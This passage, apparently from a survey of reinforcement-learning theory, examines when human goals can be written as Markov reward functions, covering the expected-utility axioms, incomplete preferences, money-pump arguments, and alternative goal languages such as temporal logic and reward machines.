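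Because the counts are known and only the rewards are unknown, the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the rewards. A linear program then searches for rewards that satisfy every inequality with the largest possible margin. If no positive margin exists, no Markov reward expresses the task. To limit the number of inequalities, the algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that choose a different action in a single state. These comparisons are enough to ensure that the acceptable policies beat all the others.

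The algorithm is useful for testing whether a reward function can express a task that somebody has already described. It cannot discover what somebody wants, because the designer has to supply the acceptable policies and a complete model of the environment.

Abel and colleagues used it to measure how common the failures are. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward function could express. Their standard environment had four states and three actions, which allows 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies. They usually made two of these acceptable. They varied the environment's size, the randomness of its transitions, the discount rate, and the number and variety of acceptable policies.

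In nearly every setting, some of the sets of acceptable policies could not be expressed by any reward function. Fewer sets could be expressed when they contained more policies, or when those policies differed more from each other. This fits the XOR argument. Two policies that differ in four states can be mixed in 14 other ways, and if Bob visits all four states, a reward that makes both policies optimal must also make all 14 mixtures optimal.

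The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks also arise outside specially constructed examples. It is much weaker evidence about human goals, because the researchers chose the acceptable policies at random, and most people don't want one of two unrelated routines while objecting to everything in between.

A second experiment used a small grid with a goal in one square and a fire in another. Bob's moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted only two extremely cautious policies, in which Bob moved sideways next to the fire and waited for a slip to carry him forward, never aiming past it. With a reward from the algorithm, a standard learning program quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues don't regard either result as better, but the usual reward contains a trade-off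 between speed and safety, just as the +10 and −5 did for the marathon runner.

### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate study trade-offs like this one by considering an agent with several rewards and a rule for ranking policies by their returns on all of them. They prove (Theorem 1) that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking as the rule, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express a rule whose ranking no weighted sum can reproduce.

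Suppose a machine makes a single choice about how to divide ten sweets between two children. It has four policies, one of which wastes two sweets and another of which wastes all ten.

| Policy | First child | Second child | Worse-off child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Somebody who cares most about the worse-off child will put C first. To get the same result from a weighted sum, with weights w₁ and w₂ for the two children, C has to beat each of the others:

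- C beats A only if 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₁.
- C beats B only if 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 10w₂.
- C beats D only if 4w₁ + 4w₂ > 0.

Adding the first two inequalities gives 8(w₁ + w₂) > 10(w₁ + w₂), which is possible only if w₁ + w₂ is negative, but the third requires it to be positive. So no weights, positive or negative, satisfy all three inequalities.

These four policies rule out weighted sums but not every reward, because a designer could reward the machine for choosing C. Theorem 1 is about rankings of all stationary policies, including those that choose at random. Suppose the machine tosses a coin to choose between A and B. Each child can now expect five sweets, so the rule ranks the coin toss above A, B and C. But under a single reward, the coin toss scores the average of A's and B's scores, which can't be higher than both.

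Memory doesn't help here, because there is nothing to remember before the coin toss. Even if the machine could score the whole history afterwards, its expected score for tossing the coin would still be an average over the possible outcomes.

But most people who worry about the worse-off child would be unhappy with the coin toss, since one child always ends up with nothing. They care about how many sweets each child actually gets, not how many each can expect. Under that goal, each history's score is the smaller of the two totals, so a reward function can express it if the state records those totals. "Look after the worse-off child" could describe either goal, so a value learner would have to find out which one the person meant before it could know whether memory would solve the problem.

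Skalse and Abate prove similar results for several other rules. One is a strict order of priority, like that of a runner who always puts avoiding injury ahead of finishing the marathon. A designer could approximate this with a reward of 1 for finishing and −1,000 for an injury. But if staying at home lowers the chance of injury by only one in ten thousand, it reduces the expected penalty by just 0.1, and the reward favours running. A bigger penalty makes the problem rarer without removing it. If the runner had only a short list of plans, some penalty would be big enough to rank them all correctly. The difficulty comes from random policies, which can differ in risk by arbitrarily small amounts. Skalse and Abate leave for future work the question of how much a person would lose by accepting an approximation.

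### Goals about probabilities

A traveller might want at least a 95% chance of catching a flight, and be indifferent to any improvement beyond that. Let u be the score for catching the flight and v the score for missing it. If the probability of catching it is p, the expected score is

pu + (1 − p)v

The traveller is indifferent between a 96% chance and a 99% chance, so the two must have the same expected score, which requires u and v to be equal. But then a 10% chance has the same expected score as well.

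Subramani and colleagues prove a general version of this result, for the goal of making some trajectory happen with at least a given probability. Their proof covers every way of scoring whole trajectories, so even a perfect memory wouldn't help. The traveller cares about the policy's chance of success, which isn't a property of any single trip.

It is unclear whether this goal is reasonable. If the traveller can raise the chance of catching the flight from 96% to 99% without giving anything up, it seems strange not to prefer 99%. If the higher chance means getting up earlier, perhaps the traveller is really trading the risk of missing the flight against an extra hour in bed, which a reward can express. Goals with thresholds like this one conflict with at least one of the axioms that economists use to justify expected utility, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether that counts against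 the goals or the axioms.

### Risk

Goals that involve risk are more common, and memory is more useful for them. Skalse and Abate give the example of a choice between a certain reward of 5 and a gamble with an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious person may well prefer the certain 5. For a single choice, the designer can easily fix this by lowering the 11 to 9, which reduces the gamble's expected reward to 4.5, so the agent will turn it down.

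Goals are harder to express when rewards build up over time. Someone who collects coins might value the collection at the square root of the number of coins, so that four coins are worth twice as much as one. Leaving discounting aside, the first coin adds 1 to the value and the second adds about 0.41. A Markov reward must give the same amount for picking up a coin in a particular place, whether it is the first coin or the hundredth.

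Theorem 2 makes this precise. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns from two Markov rewards that rank every possible trajectory in the same order. If the discount rate is at least 0.5, there are numbers a and b, with b positive, such that

G₁ = bG₂ + a

Stretching or shifting all the returns doesn't change which gambles are worth taking. So a designer who starts with one Markov reward can't find another that orders the trajectories the same way but makes the agent more cautious. This rules out the standard formulas economists use for risk aversion.

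The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent can reach each state by only one route. There, a designer can choose rewards whose total is almost any function of the original total. This works because each state already records how the agent got there, so the exception also depends on memory.

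For the coin collector, it is enough to remember the number of coins. The designer can then reward each new coin with the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one, and these rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a similar method that also allows for discounting. They add a number called the stock to the state, and update it after each reward r:

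new stock = (old stock + r) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. A policy that depends only on the state and the stock can then be optimal for many goals that involve risk, such as maximizing the average result in the worst tenth of cases. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to aim for various final scores in the video game Pong, and they selected the target score by changing the agent's starting stock.

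The stock adds far less than a complete history would, but one stock may not be enough. Someone who gambles happily with money but is very careful about their health would need a separate stock for each.

### When the environment changes

So far, each task has had only one environment. People keep many of their goals when they move house or change jobs, so a reward that represents such a goal should work in the new environment too. Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.7 that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

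Their example has two main states, which could be the left and right rooms of a house. Bob starts in either room with equal probability, and Alice wants him to press button 1 whenever he is in the left room and button 2 whenever he is in the right room. In one house, button 1 keeps him where he is and button 2 moves him to the other room. If he follows her instructions, he ends up in the left room and stays there, so she can express the task by rewarding him for being in that room. In a second house, the buttons do the opposite, so he ends up in the right room and she has to reward him for being there instead. No single reward for being in a room works in both houses.

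This is weaker evidence than it first seems, because the proof covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If Alice rewards Bob for pressing the correct button in each room, the same reward works in both houses. Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for rewards that also depend on actions, but they don't prove it.

Skalse and Abate give a more convincing reason to worry about new environments. They define modal tasks, which depend on what an agent could do as well as on what it does. Their main example is an instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. The agent never has to go back, so a reward for returning would be wrong. People care about many such things. An employee may want to be free to resign without intending to, and a patient may prefer a reversible treatment without expecting to reverse it.

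In a single, familiar environment, a reward can express a modal task. The designer lists the states from which the agent can return and penalises all the others. In a new environment, the same list may be wrong. The bottom of a ramp is safe for a robot that can drive back up, but not if somebody has replaced the ramp with a step. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 3 that every modal task has a suitable reward in each environment, but that no reward works in all of them unless the task is not really modal. The second part follows almost immediately from their definitions, so the argument rests mainly on the examples. Skalse and Abate also object that making such a list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

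To solve this problem, a robot needs to estimate what it will be able to do next. Memory isn't enough, because a robot can have a perfect record of where it has been and still not know whether the door in front of it will lock behind it. Skalse and Abate sketch a method in which the agent, while learning its main task, also learns how well it could get back to the start from each state, and receives less reward in states from which it can't return. They haven't tested the method. It may work least well when a step can't be undone, which is when it matters most, because a robot that learns from its own experience finds out that a door locks behind it only by going through.

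## When a goal can be written as a reward, and whether human values qualify

A counterexample shows that one particular goal has no Markov reward, but not how to recognise the goals that do. Bowling and colleagues list five axioms, which are conditions on what somebody wants, and prove that a Markov reward can express a goal exactly when the goal satisfies all five.

"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" treats a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. Since people rarely know how things will turn out, the preferences also cover gambles, such as a 70% chance of one history and a 30% chance of another. The environment limits which gambles a policy can produce but isn't part of the goal. A person prefers one policy to another if, from some point onwards, they prefer the gambles it produces. This definition rules out goals that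 depend on what an agent would do in a state it never reaches.

### The first four axioms

Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to justify expected utility.

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
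- Independence: adding the same chance of something else to both options doesn't change which is better. Somebody who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or some chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or some chocolate.
- Continuity: if somebody ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate third, there are odds at which a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

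Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if a utility function represents them. Here the utility function assigns a number u to each history.

Getting from this utility function to a reward takes one line. Let h be the history so far and t the next step, and write h·t for h followed by t. The reward for the step is the change in utility it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

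If the empty history has a utility of zero, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if rewards like these count. But calculating such a reward can require a perfect memory of the past.

### The fifth axiom and the theorem

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for that memory. It requires each step t to have a discount γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that adding t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their values by γ(t). An earlier step can therefore weaken or erase a preference about what comes next, but never reverse it.

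Preferences don't come with sizes, so Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of gambles. The simplest case is γ(t) = 1. Suppose that t is an hour's wait at an airport and that somebody will toss a coin to decide between a week in Rome and a week at home. They can attach the wait to Rome or to home. The axiom requires them not to care which, however much they prefer Rome, because either way they have an even chance of each week and an even chance of the wait. In general, writing γ for γ(t) and ~ for "exactly as good as", the axiom is

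[1/(1+γ)] (t·A) + [γ/(1+γ)] B ~ [1/(1+γ)] (t·B) + [γ/(1+γ)] A

where the terms in square brackets are probabilities.

The Markov Reward Theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u, a reward r and a discount γ for which the empty history has a utility of zero and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The main part of the proof is short. Define r(t) as the utility of a history that consists of t alone. In the fifth axiom, let A be the history h and let B be the empty history. The first four axioms allow us to replace each gamble with its expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) then gives the equation. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three steps gives

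u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is the usual return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. Bowling and colleagues also provide a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Engineers usually choose the discount rate, but in this theorem it comes from the person's preferences. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that recovers both the reward r and the discount rate γ from a person's answers. The person ranks single steps and pairs of identical steps, then names the odds at which each is as good as a gamble between the best and the worst. If having a step twice is worth 1.9 times as much as having it once, its discount is 0.9. The algorithm needs a manageable number of questions, but it assumes that the person satisfies the axioms and can name the odds.

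### A pair of shoes

Suppose somebody wants a pair of shoes and will receive two shoes, one after the other. Let L be receiving a left shoe and R be receiving a right shoe. This person prefers L then R to L then L, and R then L to R then R.

These preferences are perfectly sensible and can satisfy the first four axioms. One suitable utility function gives 1 to each history that ends with a matching pair and 0 to all the others. But no Markov reward can express them. By the theorem, such a reward would need

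u(L·R) = r(L) + γ(L)u(R)

u(L·L) = r(L) + γ(L)u(L)

The first has to be larger than the second. Since r(L) appears in both and γ(L) can't be negative, this requires u(R) > u(L). The other preference compares

u(R·L) = r(R) + γ(R)u(L)

u(R·R) = r(R) + γ(R)u(R)

and requires u(L) > u(R). Both can't be true, whatever the rewards and discounts are.

The solution is to record which shoes the person already has. "Receive a right shoe" then becomes two different steps, one while holding nothing and one while holding a left shoe. The designer gives a reward of 1 for any shoe that completes a pair and 0 for any other. With no discounting, left-then-right now earns 0 + 1 = 1, and left-then-left earns 0 + 0 = 0. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where a designer sees more than the learning agent does and sends it the rewards, so the designer could keep the record and calculate the rewards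 for the agent.

This example shows the difference between two easily confused objections to rewards. A preference for a matching pair, like the preference in the XOR task, violates only the fifth axiom. It has a utility function, and the remaining problem is to find a state that records enough of the past. Preferences that violate any of the first four axioms have no utility function over these histories, so recording more of the past won't help unless it changes what counts as an outcome.

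### Options that people cannot rank

Human values seem more likely to violate completeness than any other axiom. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They may not prefer either. If they value the two equally, adding a dollar to the egg should make them prefer it, just as adding a dollar to one of two ten-dollar pots would make them prefer that pot. But the dollar may make no difference, in which case they have what philosophers call a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

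No utility function can represent a gap. The person doesn't prefer the egg to the album or the album to the egg, so the two would need equal utilities. But the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so the egg with a dollar would need a higher utility than the album, even though the person doesn't prefer it to the album.

Gaps in preferences also arise in important choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A slightly higher salary abroad probably wouldn't make this decision easy. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete.

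The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that some values, such as justice and mercy, may not be comparable. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use her work to question whether a reward can express every goal. They quote her remark that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, because it has to be greater in some respect, such as length or mass. They then ask what common scale could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

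The breakfast example is less convincing than the emigration one. Someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday can easily choose between a walk and breakfast, so the question may be hard only because it lacks context. The emigrant has plenty of context and still can't rank the options.

The economist Robert Aumann criticised completeness in 1962 because it demands so much of the person who has the preferences. To rank every pair of histories, a person would have to rank a great many lives that nobody has ever thought about. Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. If somebody prefers A to B, a suitable utility function still gives A the higher number, but A may also have the higher number when the person can't rank the two.

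Another way to represent a gap is to use several utility functions and count A as better than B only if every function ranks A higher. One function might value the egg at 100 and the album at 80, and another the egg at 60 and the album at 90. Adding a dollar worth 1 to either item changes neither ranking, so the gap remains. A value learner that estimated a single function would average the two and lose the gap. With equal weights, it would value the egg at 80 and the album at 85, and would always choose the album for somebody who had never preferred it.

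*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, suggests a reasonable reply to Aumann's point about how much completeness demands. It treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and people likewise needn't have already ranked every pair of lives. This reply covers pairs that people have never considered, but not the egg and the album, which the person has compared and still has no ranking for.

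### Preferences that people construct

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people's preferences to have gaps, because people construct them from more basic reasons and values. They propose a model with three stages, called Evaluate, Commensurate, and Decide.

In the first stage, the person judges the options separately by each value that seems relevant. The emigrant might rank staying first for political freedom and leaving first for material security. In the second stage, the person tries to weigh these judgements against each other. The result depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. In the third stage, the person chooses an action using whatever ranking they have. People don't need all three stages every time, since they can store the results of earlier decisions and act out of habit.

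Suppose the emigrant has children and, thinking as a parent, gives more weight to security. At a political meeting the next day, they give more weight to freedom. A program that assumes one fixed utility function will treat at least one of these judgements as noise. If the model is right, the emigrant's separate evaluations of freedom and security may be stable, and only the weights have changed. The program would then predict the emigrant's choices better by learning those evaluations than by averaging their answers about emigration.

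Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the model but don't test it. It can also fit almost any choice, because a change in behaviour could come from a change in the evaluations, in the weighing or in the final decision. They acknowledge that decisions alone might reveal too little about the values behind them, and suggest that language models could help by supplying knowledge of what words like "helpful" mean.

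They accept that reward functions can still be useful within a narrow task, where people are usually willing to make the trade-offs that a reward needs. Bowling and colleagues discuss an autonomous taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. The taxi has to drive at some speed, so its designers have to settle on a trade-off, and a reward can record it. But the reward won't show whether they chose that trade-off because they thought it was best or because they had to choose something.

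### Money pumps

The main argument for the axioms is that anyone who violates them can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. Gustafsson illustrates this with a new professor and three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, but prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The professor starts with A, and the dean charges $20 for each swap. The professor swaps A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and is left with the original contract and $60 less.

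A professor who knew about all the offers in advance could avoid this. Accepting B would lead to paying again for A, and the professor prefers C to a version of A that costs money, so it is better to stop at C. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers. The professor again starts with A, and the dean offers to let them pay a small fee to keep it for good. If they refuse, he offers to swap A for B, and if they refuse that too, he offers to swap A for C. The professor reasons backwards:

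1. At the last offer, they would swap A for C, because they prefer C.
2. Refusing the second offer therefore leads to C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept B.
3. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. They prefer A to B even after paying the fee, so they pay it.

The professor could have kept A for free by refusing every offer. This is a strong argument against circular preferences, because the professor can avoid the loss only by choosing, at some point, an option they like less.

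It is harder to construct a money pump for people with preferential gaps. Suppose somebody has an apple and can't rank it against an orange, even if a penny or two is added to either side. They might swap the apple for the orange, and then pay a penny to swap back. Neither swap goes against their preferences, but they have lost a penny and ended up with the same apple. However, their preferences don't require them to make both swaps, so somebody trying to exploit them might only end up trading an orange for an apple.

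Gustafsson closes this loophole with a series of four offers. The person starts with the apple, and accepting any offer ends the series:

1. Keep the apple and pay one penny.
2. Keep the apple and pay two pence.
3. Swap the apple for the orange.
4. Swap the apple for the orange and pay one penny.

He adds a rule of caution that says to avoid a course of action that might lead to something worse than the alternative and can't lead to anything better. At the fourth offer, the person might choose either option. At the third, refusing might therefore lead to the orange minus a penny, which is worse than the orange, and can't lead to anything they prefer to the orange, so they should accept. At the second, they might choose either the apple minus two pence or the orange. At the first, refusing might therefore cost them two pence instead of one and can't lead to anything better, so they should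 pay the penny.

Thornley answers with a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this policy, somebody who refuses to pay one penny for the apple will also refuse to pay two. Knowing this, they have no reason to accept the first offer. They will end up with either the apple or the orange, without having paid for it. Thornley argues that, if people's strict preferences are transitive and they know which offers are coming, this policy protects them from every money pump of this kind without requiring them to act against a preference.

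Gustafsson would object that the policy takes the past into account. By the time of the second offer, the chance to pay one penny has gone, and he thinks that only the remaining options should matter. This is normally good advice, because people often lose money by trying to justify what they have already spent. But here the person has no preference between the remaining options, so they lose nothing by basing their choice on the past. The professor with circular preferences cannot avoid losing money this way. Gustafsson's case for completeness is therefore much weaker than his case against circular preferences. This also affects the rest of his argument, because he uses completeness to defend full transitivity and the version of independence that expected utility needs.

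*Why not subagents* defends the more general claim that any agent that avoids such losses must be maximising a utility function. Thornley objects that the paper considers only one rule for choosing with incomplete preferences. An agent that follows this rule has several utility functions and refuses any trade that makes things worse according to any of them. It would refuse to swap the egg for the album even if it knew that it could then swap the album for the egg plus a dollar. This rule does lead to losses, but an agent that looks ahead doesn't have to follow it. The rule in Kaivanto's *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016) bases choices on all the consistent ways of filling the gaps in an agent's preferences, taken together. It also avoids a weaker kind of money pump.

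In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Petersen turns the idea behind Thornley's policy into a formal rule. The agent may choose any currently acceptable plan that wasn't worse, at an earlier point, than another currently acceptable plan. Petersen proves that if an agent with incomplete preferences follows this rule and plans ahead, it avoids plans that are worse than another available plan, even when it is uncertain about the future.

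One worry is that such an agent gradually fills the gaps in its preferences and ends up behaving as if they were complete. Petersen replies with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict what it will choose, but that doesn't mean it preferred the hay. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that this only moves the problem to the start, because the agent picks a plan as soon as it is switched on and then acts as though its preferences were complete.

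Both views have merit for value learning. The mule's preferences are still incomplete, but its choice doesn't reveal this, any more than the marathon runner's did. To detect the incompleteness, a program would have to observe the mule choosing again from the same starting point, ideally with a little more hay on offer. People rarely get to repeat a choice between two careers or two countries.

Even a successful money pump argument would show only that the emigrant ought to have some ranking of freedom and security, so a value learner couldn't use it to work out which ranking to assign. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system built to have complete preferences might steer people towards particular careers or social structures before they have formed a preference themselves.

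### Errors and missing detail

Defenders of the axioms can also argue that many apparent violations are mistakes. Psychologists have found many ways in which people's choices depart from expected utility, but Bowling and colleagues distinguish what people want from how they pursue it. This is a fair reply when somebody would correct a choice on reflection. But it doesn't show that the underlying goals satisfy the axioms, which Bowling and colleagues state as an assumption of their theorem.

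A version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais, shows how hard it can be to tell a mistake from a preference. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an even chance of $3 million. They might also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference requires

u($1m) > ½ u($3m)

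and the second requires

⅓ u($3m) > ⅔ u($1m)

Multiplying the second inequality by 1.5 gives ½ u($3m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first. The second pair of gambles is a two-in-three chance of playing the first pair, so this combination of preferences violates independence.

Someone who sees this arithmetic might decide that they made a mistake. Someone else might say that leaving with nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed million, because they would have only themselves to blame. For the second person, "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down a million" are different outcomes with different utilities, so the contradiction disappears. A program should correct the first person's choice and respect the second's, but it can't tell the two people apart from their choices alone.

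Gustafsson discusses a similar case, in which somebody prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular. But perhaps the person feels like a coward if they stay at home when they could have gone mountaineering, and not when they could have gone to Rome. Then there are two ways of staying at home, and the preferences are no longer circular. Adding the missing detail works in the same way as recording the shoes, or as including the person's current goal in the input to a reward function.

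But if we could add any detail we liked, no choice would violate the axioms. Even the professor could claim that holding contract A after three swaps is a different outcome from holding it at the start. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. This restriction is sensible, but it means somebody has to judge which differences it can be rational to care about before testing the axioms. A value learner would need to make the same judgement about cowardice and regret, which it can't derive from the five axioms.

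### An evolutionary objection

Abel and colleagues would keep rewards, but they ask researchers to recognise what they give up by using them and to stay open to other ways of describing goals. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take up this suggestion and argue that living things violate two of the five axioms.

Their first argument, about completeness, is that evolution produces organisms that survive in very different ways, and it makes no sense to rank grass against grasshoppers. They conclude that no reward can represent the ultimate goal of a living thing, which is to persist and reproduce, because this goal only sets a minimum standard and doesn't rank the many ways of meeting it. This doesn't follow, because completeness concerns the preferences of a single agent, and a grasshopper's preferences don't have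 to cover being grass. A minimum standard also does rank outcomes, since it puts everything that meets the standard above everything that doesn't, with ties within each group.

Their second argument, about independence, is better. An animal dies if its temperature, acidity or other conditions go outside certain limits. Hamidi and Deacon describe its goal as gathering food while keeping risk within a budget. Suppose an animal accepts at most a 1% risk of death. A dangerous meadow offers 10 units of food with a 2% risk, and a safe one offers 4 units with no risk. The animal prefers the safe meadow because the dangerous one exceeds its limit. If each option is then changed to include an even chance of staying in the burrow, with no food and no risk, the dangerous meadow offers 5 units on average with a 1% risk, and the safe one offers 2 units with no risk. The dangerous meadow is now within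 the limit and provides more food, so the animal's preference reverses.

If an animal's goal includes a limit on its probability of dying, as the reversal requires, no reward can express that goal. The physical limits on an animal's body don't show that it has such a goal. An animal dies when its actual temperature gets too high, and a reward can represent that with a large penalty for any history in which this happens. To find out whether an animal has a limit on its probability of dying or just a large penalty for death, a researcher would need to see how it responds to small changes in risk on both sides of the supposed limit.

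## Richer languages for goals, and learning objectives in them

When no Markov reward can express a goal, a designer can try writing the goal in another language, such as logic or a computer program. Abel and Ho compare these languages using the distinction from linguistics between syntax, the form of a sentence, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event.

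The syntax of a goal is the reward function, formula or program that someone writes down, and its semantics is the preference over policies that this expresses. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" lead to roughly the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan for, because choosing one dish takes less thought than listing all the restaurants to avoid. One language for goals can therefore be better than another because it expresses more preferences or because it makes the same preferences easier to use. Distributional reinforcement learning tracks the whole distribution of possible returns, not only the average. If it then ranks policies by the average, it expresses the same preferences as an ordinary reward, but the extra detail can still help an agent generalise.

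### One goal in three languages

Suppose a delivery robot has to visit A and then B without ever entering C, and stops for good once it has succeeded. A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor, with a junction J between them. The robot starts at J and has enough battery for three moves.

A reward that depends only on the robot's position can't express this goal. Let a and b be the rewards for arriving at A and B, and compare three journeys:

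- A, J, B succeeds and earns a + γ²b.
- B, J, A visits them in the wrong order and earns b + γ²a.
- A, J, A never reaches B and earns a + γ²a.

All three journeys get the same reward for passing through J, so we can leave it out. The successful journey beats the one in the wrong order only if a > b, and it beats the one that never reaches B only if b > a. These conditions can't both hold, for much the same reason as with the pair of shoes.

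Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express the goal in one line. It adds words about time to ordinary logic, including "eventually" (◇), "always" (□), "next" and "until". With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the goal is

◇(A ∧ ◇B) ∧ □¬C

In words, the robot visits A, later visits B, and never enters C. This formula allows the robot to pass through B on its way to A, as long as it returns to B afterwards. If the customer objects, the designer can add "not B until A". A formula is either true or false of a whole journey, and a policy ranks higher the more likely it is to make the formula true.

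A reward machine expresses the same goal as a small diagram of states and transitions:

```
          enters A               enters B, reward 1
 start ------------> A visited --------------------> done
   |                     |
   | enters C            | enters C
   v                     v
 failed                failed
```

Every other move earns 0 and leaves the machine in the same state. The reward for each move depends only on the robot's position and the machine's state. On a grid of 25 squares, the four machine states give only 100 combinations, which ordinary reinforcement learning can easily handle.

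A short program can also score the finished journey:

```
visited_A = no
for each place in the journey:
    if place is C:                  return 0
    if place is A:                  visited_A = yes
    if place is B and visited_A:    return 1
return 0
```

Leaving discounting aside, all three versions give a score of 1 to the same journeys and 0 to the rest, so they have the same semantics, but they are useful for different things. A customer who stops caring about C can delete "□¬C" from the formula or one line from the program. The machine is the most convenient for training, because the robot can use it to track its progress at every step. The program is the easiest to extend. With a different last line, it could give partial credit for reaching A, and it could also count repeated successes, as many of the games people invented for Davidson and colleagues do. A single formula can't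 do either, because it can only be true or false.

Discounting breaks the equivalence between the reward machine and the formula. With γ = 0.9, a 60% chance of finishing on step 5 is worth about 0.39 under the reward machine and certain success on step 30 is worth about 0.05, even though certain success ranks higher under the formula.

### Changing the reward without changing the goal

Designers often help an agent learn by adding rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston Marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also aims to beat the previous day's time.

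Suppose the runner earns 1 point for every minute they take off the previous day's time and loses nothing for getting slower. A runner who improves from 30 minutes to 25 and stays there earns 5 points in total. One who alternates between 30 minutes and 29 earns a point every two days indefinitely and overtakes the first runner within two weeks, so the extra reward has changed the goal.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to s′:

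γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the added rewards sum to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero as T grows. The rest depends only on the starting state, so every policy gets the same bonus and the ranking of policies doesn't change. The runner therefore loses a point for each minute of backsliding. In Abel and Ho's terms, this kind of shaping changes a goal's syntax but preserves its semantics.

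A shaping reward of this kind also isn't a goal, since by itself it ranks all policies equally. If the runner gives up on the marathon but still wants to get faster, the designer has to add a separate reward for speed.

### Combining goals with "and", "or" and "not"

*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse et al., 2020) defines logical operations directly on rewards. Suppose a robot has to finish next to an object, and earns 1 for a suitable object and 0 for any other. "And" takes the smaller of two rewards, "or" takes the larger, and "not" swaps the 1s and 0s.

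| Robot finishes at | Blue | Square | Blue and square | Blue or square | Not blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red square | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same operations work on what the robot has learned. For each task, it learns a separate value for every place it could finish, including the unsuitable ones. While learning the value of one place, it receives a heavy penalty for finishing anywhere else. A robot that has learned "blue" and "square" separately can take the smaller of the two values for each place and head for the place with the highest result. It reaches the blue square without further training. The robot avoids the mistake of averaging the rat's two routes to the cheese because it combines what it knows about destinations before choosing a route.

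The algebra's assumptions exclude many problems, though Abel and Ho describe them as minor. According to *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026), actions must have predictable results, rewards are not discounted, reaching a goal state ends the task, all tasks share the same rewards up to that point, and only two final rewards are possible. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the guarantees cover only tasks of reaching a state, though in practice designers can relax the requirement that actions have predictable results.

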